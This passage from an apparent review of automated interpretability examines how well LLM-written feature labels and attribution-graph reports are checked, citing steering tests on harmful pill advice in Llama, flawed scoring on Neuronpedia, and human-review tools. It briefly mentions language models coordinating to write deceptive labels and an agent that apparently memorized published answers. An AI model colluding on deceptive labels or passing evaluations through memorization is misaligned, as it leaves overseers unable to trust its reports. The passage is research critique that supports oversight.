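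We could test this by training a policy with a known, rare fault, such as a delivery robot that ignores fire alarms on one floor, and counting how often the report mentions it. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues ran this test. The closest result comes from 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, where the annotated graph should include the state or country that links the city to the capital. The system found it in 97. In two, the features for the state or country were in the graph but the system missed them, and in the last they weren't in the graph.

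That is an impressive rate for a step the researchers expected. But the instructions also told the model to prefer specific place names and keep intermediate reasoning steps, which is what the researchers were testing for. Nobody can write such an instruction for a fault they don't know about. The Wikipedia experiment could be a more open test if people read a random sample of the 990 graphs the model rejected, but Patel and colleagues report no such check.

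An AI system also can't recover information that the explanation leaves out. If an attribution graph represents part of the computation only as error nodes, a language model reading the graph gets no more information about that part than a person does.

### Good labels for the parts, but no account of the whole

Patel and colleagues tested this problem directly on about 200 addition prompts. The automatic groups had labels such as "plus signs" and "year digits", which rarely reflected the rules for the last digit and the rough total that earlier work had found. Only 12 of 1,885 labels named any arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model used the labels to pick the right feature out of ten 87 percent of the time. The labels described what the features had in common but not how the model adds.

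Another test is to change a part and see whether the whole responds as its label suggests. Arora and colleagues did this with a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. It did so in 28 percent of its normal responses. The table shows what happened when they changed the activity of five groups:

| Automatic label | Harmful advice with the group off | Harmful advice with its activity doubled |
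|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label, "safety redirect", fits, because the model gave far more harmful advice with that group switched off. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful responses, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what those labels suggest. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is actually responsible for following instructions in general. The system found groups that affect the model's behavior, but someone who relied on the labels to make the model safer could have switched off the wrong one.

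In a stricter test, a new reader would get only the finished report and make predictions about prompts the report's author hadn't seen. Bashir and colleagues' rebuilding test does something similar for short programs. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues tried this with their annotated graphs.

### Who checks the reader?

If one language model writes the labels and another scores them, a good score may not show that the labels are right. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. Incorrectly marked examples had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that counted marks without using the description scored 0.969 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. This rule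 relied on information about how many marks the incorrect examples carried, but a version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The current version of the software that Paulo and colleagues released has similar flaws.

Chen found no sign that the two language models he tested were counting marks. As a control, he also gave the scorer a description of a different feature. On text without the giveaway patterns, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had a wrong one. So the descriptions contain real information, but a high score alone isn't enough to show it. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the description.

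Another way to check the model's answers is to compare them with those of experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 run its own experiments on six circuits that researchers had already explained. It often agreed with the researchers, but no more often than a model that read a fixed set of results once. Some disagreements may have been due to expert error. For example, the experts had described one attention head as looking at the previous token, but that token got the most attention in only 42 percent of 150 examples. Agreement can also be misleading, because Claude seemed to have memorized the published answer for at least one task. Haklay and colleagues propose instead checking whether parts with the same description are interchangeable inside the model, which requires no expert labels.

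*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has people check descriptions written by language models. Three different models each describe the same 16,384 features, and the software shows where the descriptions agree. An expert inspects a small selection and records whether each description is right or what went wrong, such as a missed spelling pattern or a feature with no pattern. A classifier then extends these judgements to the remaining features. Three experts tried the system. It makes human checking practical, but the classifier also needs checking, and the three language models can share the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels.

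People can estimate the overall error rate by reading a small random sample of labels. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one error about 95 percent of the time, whether there were 16,384 labels or a million. But if a model had mislabelled only ten features in a million, the same sample would almost certainly miss them all, and they could be the features a safety inspector most needed to see.
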